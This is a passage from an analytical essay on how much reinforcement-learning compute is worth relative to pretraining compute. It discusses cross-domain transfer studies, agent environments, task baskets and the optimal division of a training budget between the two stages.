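If the first four groups count equally, Qwen's average gain is 45% of its gain in mathematics, so matching an across-the-board gain from pretraining would take 2.2 times as many tenfold increases in RL compute as matching it in mathematics alone. But almost all of the general group's gain comes from CoQA, a conversational question-answering test on which Qwen's score rose from 12% to 54%. Without CoQA, the share falls to 30% and the multiple rises to 3.4. Gemma's average gain without CoQA is slightly below zero, so no amount of the same RL would match any gain from pretraining.

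Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a shift in the strategies that models use. They compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after RL, on 240 questions, and found that the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. In their mathematical model, RL favours the strategies that worked on the training problems. Performance on a new task improves if those strategies suit it, and falls if the task needs a strategy that RL has made rare. Assuming a fixed list of strategies is a large simplification, but the model explains how the same mathematics problems could help one language model at a task and hurt another.

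### Which domains help each other

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They ran RL on Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, training separately on 3,000 problems from each domain, and tested every resulting model in all six domains.

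Scores in mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain the model had trained on, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only when the model trained on problems from the same domain. The suggested explanation is that pretraining text contains so much mathematics, code and science that almost any RL brings out what the model has already learned there. Training on other domains readily raised scores on the easier mathematics and programming tests, but did much less for harder ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench.

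Transfer complicates the exchange rate because it depends on both the domain used for training and the domain being tested. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one domain at a time. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others never do, raised its score on the MATH500 test by 12 points, or 61% of the 19.6-point gain from training on mathematics itself. Mathematics training raised the puzzle score by 9 points, only 12% of the 76-point gain from training on the puzzles.

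Coding results were worse. After the same mathematics training, the model's score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP, another set of basic programming tasks. Training on a number game called CountDown lowered the average score on the two tests from 67% to 30%.

Other studies report broader transfer, or at least less damage. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) finds that models trained by RL on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores on general reasoning and programming tests. It presents this as effective transfer, but an unchanged score is what zero transfer would produce. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics harms performance in other areas less than training a model to imitate worked solutions does, though gains outside mathematics are limited.

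*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a striking case of broad transfer. RL on eight graph problems raised the MATH-500 score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 21.0%. That model was already specialised for mathematics, so RL may have drawn out existing skill. Llama models in the same study improved on the trained domain but showed little transfer.

### Learning how to answer

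Some apparent transfer is probably the model learning to answer in the format the test expects. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the 7B base model scored 0.3% on logic-grid puzzles. After RL on programming problems it scored 31.2%, about the same as the 31.5% scored by a version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. The base model could probably already solve some of the puzzles but had been returning answers that the scoring program couldn't read, since programming practice is unlikely to have taught it that much logic.

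The same effect can be mistaken for forgetting. Li and colleagues found that code training left the base model with a rigid style of output, so the scoring program often couldn't extract its answers to mathematics questions. They also found that scores fell sharply when the prompt template used in testing differed from the one used in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) tries to avoid this problem. It trains agents on mathematics alone, with a code interpreter, and gives them a standard tool interface and prompt template meant to work in any domain.

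The gain from learning the answer format should arrive early in RL and not recur, because a model has to learn the format only once. If so, the transfer measured in a short run overstates what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring. In the GURU study, a model trained on harder mathematics problems did better on AIME but ended 9 points lower on HumanEval than one trained on a mixture of difficulties, and its HumanEval score collapsed only after about 100 steps. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether the transferred fraction holds steady over several tenfold increases in compute, as an exchange rate requires.

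### Agents that act in an environment

Transfer has been weakest for agents, which take many actions in sequence instead of writing one answer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding a product in an online shop), Sokoban (pushing a box to a target on a grid) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks). Each run lasted 150 steps and was repeated with three random seeds.

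| RL training | Gain in that environment (points) | Average change in the other three | Average gain across all four ÷ own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 17% |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 13% |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 17% |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 17% |

All twelve scores outside the trained environment fell. With four environments and no transfer, the last column would be 25%. The losses push it lower, so matching a gain across all four would take six to eight times as many decades of compute. The transferred fraction is about −0.1 in three of the four rows. If it stayed at −0.1 with ten environments, losses in the other nine would cancel 90% of the trained environment's gain, and the average gain across all ten would be 1% of it.

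Training environments with long descriptions and long plans best preserved the model's skills elsewhere. Realism didn't explain the differences between environments, since the abstract Sokoban puzzles preserved the model's skill at laboratory tasks better than the household chores did, though the chores resemble those tasks more closely. Adding irrelevant text to what the agent reads, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, helped in every combination that Liu and colleagues tested. Yet most scores outside the trained environment still ended lower than they started. The model was small and trained on one narrow task at a time, and a developer who mixed the four environments would probably avoid much of the loss.

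### Can enough environments produce general skill?

Training on a mix of domains does seem to work for covering them all. In the GURU experiments, a single run on all 18,000 problems matched or beat the specialised runs on each domain's tests. The mixed run didn't save compute, because it had six times as many problems as each specialised run. The result is evidence for the constant factor, in which covering six domains takes about as much compute as six separate runs and training on one domain doesn't interfere with learning the others.

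In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis), writes that laboratories are betting on broader transfer. They expect that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will acquire general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors. This means they expect the transferred fraction to rise as the number of trained domains grows. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.5, RL in one more domain would raise a ten-domain average by 0.55 of its local gain instead of 0.19.

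In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that skills transfer well because the training data are so specific. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. If skills transferred well, he argues, laboratories wouldn't need to buy data for each one. But the purchases would also make sense if transfer were only partial, since direct training in a valuable domain can be worth the money even when other training supplies half the gain.

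Patel's other objection matters more for the exchange rate because it concerns domains that a developer can't train in directly. RL needs "grindable" tasks, his term for tasks that thousands of copies of a model can attempt in parallel from the same starting point. A software repository allows this, but a live shopping site blocks bots, and nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times. Developers can build copies of websites, at some expense, but for elections and companies they depend entirely on transfer. Patel also quotes Dario Amodei saying that models can do worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on. He takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't carry over fully to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

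Scale AI, which sells training data and environments to developers, takes a middle position. Its head of product for agents and RL environments, Chetan Rane, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that there is proof of some generalisation "but there are fundamental limitations". More than half of Scale's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Rane also saw the laboratories' models diverging as some companies concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer uses. We would expect this divergence if transfer is narrow, because each model would improve mostly where its developer trains it. However, Scale has a commercial interest in this view, because developers would buy more environments if they needed a separate one for every skill.

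There is little public evidence that training on a broader range of problems improves performance outside the training domains. The GURU models, trained on six domains, were tested outside them on instruction following and on LiveBench, which mixes tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model did no better on either test than the best model trained on a narrower range of problems. The 32-billion-parameter model showed a small gain on LiveBench, scoring 34% against 29% for the better of two mathematics specialists, and tied with one of them on instruction following.

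OpenAI's models give some indirect evidence that the gains from its extra RL went beyond mathematics. The rough comparison of GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 on broad capability indices gave a slope ratio of 1.7 to 2.5, no worse than Ord's 3 on AIME. If the extra RL had improved only mathematics, the ratio on a broad index should have been much worse. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many domains that RL covered, so the result could come from transfer between domains or from training on many of them.

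### Skills that pretraining hardly teaches

An AIME-based rate can also understate how much pretraining a given amount of RL is worth. Some skills, such as operating a particular program through a long series of clicks, barely appear in human-written text, so pretraining on more text does little to teach them. The pretraining slope b_pt is then close to zero, and no feasible increase in pretraining matches even a modest amount of RL.

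The GURU study tested two families of models trained by RL on mathematics on logic-grid puzzles. One family scored 0.6% at 7 billion parameters and 1.2% at 32 billion, while the other scored 1.0% and 0.5%. Making the model more than four times larger therefore raised the score by about half a point in one family and lowered it by about half a point in the other. GURU's own 7-billion-parameter model, whose RL included such puzzles, scored 39%. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added a whole point, matching that gain of about 38 points would take about 38 tenfold increases.

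Part of that gap is probably due to answer format. The puzzles in this collection require a table in a set layout, which a model trained only on mathematics has not been trained to produce. Li and colleagues' instruction-tuned model scored 31.5% on a similar test before they applied any of their own RL. So the 38 decades measure how poorly more pretraining alone would do, and ordinary instruction tuning might close much of the gap. However, the GURU models also solved puzzles that their base models missed even in many attempts, which the researchers take as a sign of a new skill.

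RL also can't improve a skill unless the model already succeeds at it sometimes. In SciWorld, the Llama model that Liu and colleagues used almost never succeeded, even after extensive RL, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. RL worked only after the model had imitated expert demonstrations. Patel likewise writes that the model must start with some chance of finding the right solution.

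RL can be very effective where that chance is small but real. On the BoxNet task, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. RL on mathematics alone raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%, and adding some coding problems to the training raised the second figure to 67%. On the 2024 AIME, by contrast, RL on mathematics lowered the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%. For someone who can check many attempts, that RL would therefore help a great deal on BoxNet but not on the AIME.

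Developers can also shrink the set of skills that only RL can teach by changing the pretraining data. If they generate puzzle solutions or recordings of software use and add them to that data, the pretraining slope for those skills rises. A claim that pretraining can't teach a skill therefore holds only for a given mixture of data.

### The rate depends on the basket

Both corrections fit in one formula. If domain i has weight w_i, and b_pt,i and b_RL,i are its two slopes, the ratio of slopes that goes into the exponent is

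ratio = Σ (w_i × b_pt,i) / Σ (w_i × b_RL,i)

In a hypothetical basket of two domains, mathematics and operating some unfamiliar software, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 30 points in mathematics and none in the software. Each tenfold increase in RL compute, scaled up in both domains together, adds 10 points in mathematics and 20 in the software. The ratio of pretraining's gain to RL's is 3 with all the weight on mathematics, 1.8 with a quarter of the weight on the software, and 1 with half. The models and the training are the same in all three cases, and only the weights differ.

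The choice of test also changes which published model looks like the better result of RL. At 32 billion parameters, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained by RL on mathematics, scores 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, while GURU's more general model scores 34.9%. Averaged over all 17 tests in the GURU study, GURU's model scores 54.2% and Open-Reasoner-Zero scores 47.5%.

Averaging scores across domains also assumes that a gain in one makes up for a shortfall in another. But a better mathematics score doesn't help a company that needs an agent to complete every step of a job if the agent can't operate the payroll software. The agent's value to that company depends on its weakest domain. If RL can improve that domain and pretraining can't, no amount of extra pretraining compute can replace the RL. An exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute therefore means little without the tasks it is based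 on, their weights, and which of them the RL covered. Ord's figure, for example, is a rate for competition mathematics.

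## How should a fixed training budget be divided?

Once a developer has chosen the tasks it cares about, the best split of training compute between pretraining and RL depends on how steeply performance rises with compute in each stage. A tenfold increase in RL takes more compute the more RL the developer already does.

### What a tenfold increase costs

Let r be the RL ratio, which is RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute, the whole training run takes 1 + r. Multiplying RL by ten raises the total to 1 + 10r, so total training compute grows by a factor of

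(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

The table below gives this factor at several ratios. The last two columns compare the gain from ten times more RL compute with the gain from spending the same extra compute on pretraining. They use the slopes from the first section's example, 30 points per tenfold increase in compute for pretraining and 10 for RL.

| RL ratio before the increase | Total training compute grows by | Gain from 10x more RL | Gain from the same extra compute in pretraining |
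|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09x | 10 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 1.8x | 10 | 8.4 |
| 0.33 | 3.25x | 10 | 18 |
| 1 | 5.5x | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 9.2x | 10 | 59 |

The two gains are equal at an RL ratio of about 0.13. Above that, a tenfold increase in RL gives less than pretraining would, but a smaller increase can still be worthwhile until the ratio reaches a third.

Ord describes the early gains from RL as effectively free because RL started with so little compute relative to pretraining. He estimates that RL compute grew a millionfold up to late 2025. That growth would have at most doubled total training compute only if RL started at a millionth of pretraining compute or less. For a pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a millionth is 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a quarter of what Microsoft used on Phi-4-reasoning. Another millionfold increase, starting from equal RL and pretraining compute, would multiply the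 total by 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million.

In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to spending as much on RL as on pretraining. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling RL a further 10x or 100x. If RL compute starts at 0.1 times pretraining compute, a hundredfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 10. If it starts at 0.3 times, the same increase multiplies the total by about 24.

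The case for a tenfold increase in RL compute also depends on how much compute the alternative would take. By Ord's rule, the increase raises scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens per answer. Suppose that RL has used r times as much compute as pretraining, and that answering users takes D times as much as pretraining over the model's life. Tripling the tokens then takes an extra 2D, while ten times as much RL takes an extra 9r, so RL takes less compute as long as r is below about 0.22D. Ord notes that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. The threshold for r is about 0.22 if D is 1 and about 1.1 if D is 5. A developer with many users can therefore justify more RL than the training budget alone would suggest.

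### The best division with two logarithmic terms

Suppose the score is the sum of a pretraining term and an RL term, where P and R are the compute spent on each:

score = a + b_pt × log₁₀ P + b_RL × log₁₀ R, with P + R fixed

One more FLOP of pretraining adds b_pt / (P × ln 10) points, and one more FLOP of RL adds b_RL / (R × ln 10). If these differ, moving a FLOP from the weaker use to the stronger one raises the score. At the best division they are equal, so

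R / P = b_RL / b_pt, and RL share = b_RL / (b_pt + b_RL)

The best division gives each stage compute in proportion to its slope. Ord doesn't calculate this division, but his figures imply that the pretraining slope is three times the RL slope, so RL should get 25% of the budget. They also imply the marginal rates in the first section, where one more unit of RL compute is worth about 33 units of pretraining compute at an RL ratio of 0.01 and a third of a unit at a ratio of 1.

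The best RL share of the budget depends much less on the slope ratio than the proportional exchange rate does. As the slope ratio rises from 1 to 4, the RL increase that matches 100x more pretraining goes from 100x to 100,000,000x, but the best RL share falls only from 50% to 20%. Even if we only know that the matching RL increase is between 10,000x and 1,000,000x, we know that the best RL share is between a quarter and a third.

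Making RL compute more or less effective by a constant factor doesn't change the best share. If every FLOP of RL became ten times as effective, the score would rise by 10 points however the budget was divided, and the best share would still be 25%.

The best share also stays the same as the budget grows, so a developer should scale both stages together. With slopes of 30 for pretraining and 10 for RL, ten times as much total compute adds 40 points, compared with 30 if only pretraining grows tenfold. This is compatible with Ord's argument that RL alone can't deliver another GPT level, but RL would still supply a quarter of the gain from each larger training run.

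The formula treats the two stages as independent, but each rollout takes more compute with a larger model. Wilhelm and Kao point out that the same RL budget therefore produces fewer rollouts and fewer updates. Under the usual pretraining rule, ten times more compute produces a model with about three times as many parameters, so the same RL compute produces about a third as many rollouts. If the gain from RL depends on the number of rollouts, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute reduces that gain by 5 points, the same as cutting RL compute to about a third. The effective pretraining slope is then 25 points per tenfold increase, and the best RL share rises to 29%. Ord's pretraining slope may already include some of this loss.

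### Chess, and a model with three stages

The best RL shares that Shen and colleagues calculated for chess, 20% to 28%, span the 25% implied by Ord's figures, but this may well be a coincidence. In chess the best share rises with the budget. It starts at 5% for the smallest model at its smallest budget and happens to pass 25% at budgets that suit an academic experiment. At frontier budgets, the same trend would put it nearer to half. Ord's figures describe a different skill and models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute. His slope ratio also depends on two uncertain conversions, and other defensible values for them give shares up to 33%.

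Researchers have also calculated the best way to divide a training budget outside chess. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much simpler learner that goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and RL on a single budget. In pretraining, the learner works out from unlabelled data which part of its input carries useful information. In fine-tuning, it gets a correction after every decision, but some corrections are wrong (20% in one of the main calculations). In RL, it gets a reward only if all six decisions in an episode are right.

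A learner that guesses at random earns a reward in only one episode in 64, so RL alone makes almost no progress for a long time at first. Fine-tuning shortens that period. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems. With RL alone, its reward stayed near zero at first.

Pretraining got the largest share of the compute in this model. The best RL share rose with the budget at first and then fell. A longer fine-tuning stage raises the level that RL eventually reaches, so more compute should go to fine-tuning at larger budgets. When the corrections in the fine-tuning data are perfect, fine-tuning is the better use of compute, and the best RL share grows as the corrections get worse.

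Shen and colleagues could not have found this pattern, because they used the same fine-tuning recipe for every model. But the learner in the London model is a single-layer network with fixed pretrained features, and the calculation leaves out the resources needed to obtain good corrections. It shows that the best RL share need not keep rising as budgets grow, but it can't give the percentage to use for language models.

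### Guesses at the optimal ratio

Before either of these studies, people on the forum LessWrong had discussed the optimal ratio with almost no data. In a discussion of GPT-5, one commenter thought it would be an unlikely coincidence if the 4:1 ratio of pretraining to RL FLOP that comes from equal chip time were also optimal. The commenter mentioned 40:1 in favour of pretraining and 1:10 in favour of RL as other possibilities, to illustrate the uncertainty, not as estimates.

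A commenter on Ord's essay expected RL's slope to be 1.5 to 2 times shallower than pretraining's, rather than 3 times, partly because developers would supply better training problems as RL became expensive. The formula above then gives a best RL share of 33% to 40%.

Another comment there argued that developers might spend 70% of their compute on RL at 10²⁸ FLOP, even if 5% were the best share for abilities that both stages can teach. One reason was that a growing collection of RL environments, for skills that a model can't learn from ordinary text, could take most of the compute. Another was that natural text would run out at about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, while RL could keep using more compute. The comment also predicted that developers would spend at least 10–30% on each stage as long as both keep scaling, because the stages do different things.

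The table shows the slope ratio at which each share would be best. The last column gives the increase in total compute needed to make up for the wrong division if the ratio is really 3.

| RL share | Origin | Slope ratio at which it is best | Total compute needed if the ratio is really 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 40:1 in favour of pretraining | 40 | 1.5x |
| 5% | Supposed optimum for shared abilities | 19 | 1.25x |
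| 20% | Equal chip time; lower end of the chess range | 4 | 1.01x |
| 25% | Ord's slopes | 3 | 1x |
| 50% | Equal FLOP | 1 | 1.14x |
| 70% | Possible practice | 0.43 | 1.5x |
| 91% | 1:10 in favour of RL | 0.1 | 3.5x |

Spending 70% on RL can be the right choice, because the slope ratio depends on the basket of tasks. In the previous section's example of mathematics and unfamiliar software, if the software gets three-quarters of the weight, the slope ratio is 0.43 and the best RL share is 70%. The commenter's two figures can therefore both be right, for different baskets.

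The same comment argued that if the two stages scale differently, the best ratio must drift until nearly all compute goes to one of them. That isn't true of logarithmic gains, for which the best share never changes. It can happen under other laws, but not always in the direction one would expect. Suppose each stage removes its own kind of error, so that

error = A / P^p + B / R^q

and RL scales worse, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. At the best division, R grows as P^((p + 1) / (q + 1)), so RL compute should grow 15-fold for every tenfold increase in pretraining. RL takes an increasing share because the errors it has been slow to remove are the ones that remain.

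### Can we infer the exchange rate from developers' budgets?

If a developer divides its compute as well as possible, its slope ratio equals its pretraining compute divided by its RL compute. On that assumption, the ratio is about 1 for Grok 4, which used about equal compute for each. It is about 27 for R1-Zero, based on DeepSeek's chip-hours, and more than 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on Google's post-training. Ord's illustrative figure for o1 implies a ratio of 100.

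These numbers can't all describe the same pair of curves, and the high ones probably reflect how new RL was. A developer at an RL ratio of 0.01 had a strong reason to use more RL compute, and OpenAI increased its own tenfold in four months. The direction of change in a developer's RL share is better evidence than its level, because a developer that raises the share presumably believes the marginal rate is above 1.

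Even if a developer had finished adjusting its division of compute, its choice would be weak evidence of the slope ratio, because the score barely changes near the best division. With a slope ratio of 3, a developer could give RL any share between 10% and 50% and need at most 14% more compute than at the best division to reach the same score. Someone who assumed the share was optimal would infer a slope ratio of 9 from a 10% share and 1 from a 50% share.

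More recent evidence is weaker. KrASIA's *Xiaomi's Luo Fuli says Claude Fable 5 is an interim step* quotes the head of Xiaomi's model team speculating that Anthropic's model has several times as many parameters as the strongest open models and also took significant compute for RL. That would fit a developer scaling both stages together, but it is a competitor's guess. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, reports that the coding-software company Cursor increased RL 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute on post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. If that is right, and nearly all of the post-training was RL, the RL ratio was at least 0.05 before the increase, and the increase roughly doubled total compute. Because Cursor sells only a coding tool, it trains for a narrow range of tasks, so its RL share is weak evidence of what a general-purpose developer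 should do.

Several other things affect budgets besides the returns to compute.

**Reusing a base model.** A developer can keep adding RL to an existing base model, as Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but making the model larger means pretraining a new one from scratch and repeating the RL. With slopes of 30 and 10, a new base needs 2.15 times as much pretraining compute to add 10 points. If the developer has to supply all of that compute and repeat the RL, ten times more RL on the old base takes less compute up to an RL ratio of about 0.27, instead of 0.13. A developer may therefore favour RL only because it has already pretrained a base model or, as may have happened at OpenAI, because its newer pretraining runs weren't working.

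The supply of text may limit pretraining. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* considers a hypothetical training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, respectively. Repeating text up to about five times works almost as well as using new text, so the larger dataset could supply about 200 trillion tokens, half of what the run would ideally use.

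A developer that runs out of text can still train a larger model on what it has. We can estimate the effect from the exponents that Shen and colleagues quote for language models, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. If the developer starts from the best combination of the two, ten times more compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss when both can grow. When only the model can grow, the first tenfold increase removes about 25%, and the second removes about 15% of what remains. If the pretraining slope in benchmark points also halves, the ratio of the pretraining slope to the RL slope falls from 3 to 1.5, and the best RL share rises from 25% to 40%. A developer might therefore spend a larger share of its compute on RL even if RL has not improved.

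**Serving costs.** A larger model costs more each time someone uses it, so a developer may stop enlarging its models well before more pretraining stops helping. It can still pretrain a small model on far more text than the usual rule recommends, which adds training compute without raising the serving cost per token. GPT-5's apparent size is therefore not good evidence of how much OpenAI spent on pretraining it. Some LessWrong readers took its unchanged base as a sign that OpenAI expected little from more pretraining. Others replied that a small model may have had a great deal of pretraining, and that a developer limited to small models would have to use its compute this way if the optimal ratio is close to 40:1.

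**Chip utilisation.** Developers' budgets are fixed in chip-hours, not FLOP. If RL gets fewer FLOP from each chip-hour by a constant factor, the formula still applies, but the best share of 25% refers to chip time. By an estimate in a comment on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, chips writing rollouts for a model with 250 billion active parameters would run at about 12% of capacity, compared with roughly 40% in pretraining. If updating the model runs at pretraining speed, RL as a whole gets about 60% as many FLOP per chip-hour, so a quarter of the chip time would be about 17% of the FLOP. If RL got only a fifth as many FLOP per chip-hour, its share of the FLOP would be 6%, and an analyst who counted FLOP would infer a slope ratio of 15 when the true ratio was 3.

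RL also takes calendar time, because each training step has to wait for the rollouts. At the comment's estimate of about 0.3 hours per step, a developer has time for only about 6,400 steps in three months. It could generate rollouts twice as fast by leaving the chips' memory half empty, but that would lower utilisation further. A developer that stops RL after three months may have run out of time while RL still had higher returns than pretraining.

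Final training runs use only a minority of a developer's compute. If RL needs more experiments than pretraining, a developer that splits its final run evenly between the two uses more than half of its compute on RL overall. The difference between the final-run split and the overall split should be smaller for companies behind the frontier, which in theory need fewer experiments because they can learn from others. However, Denain and Wu find the figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI inconclusive on this.
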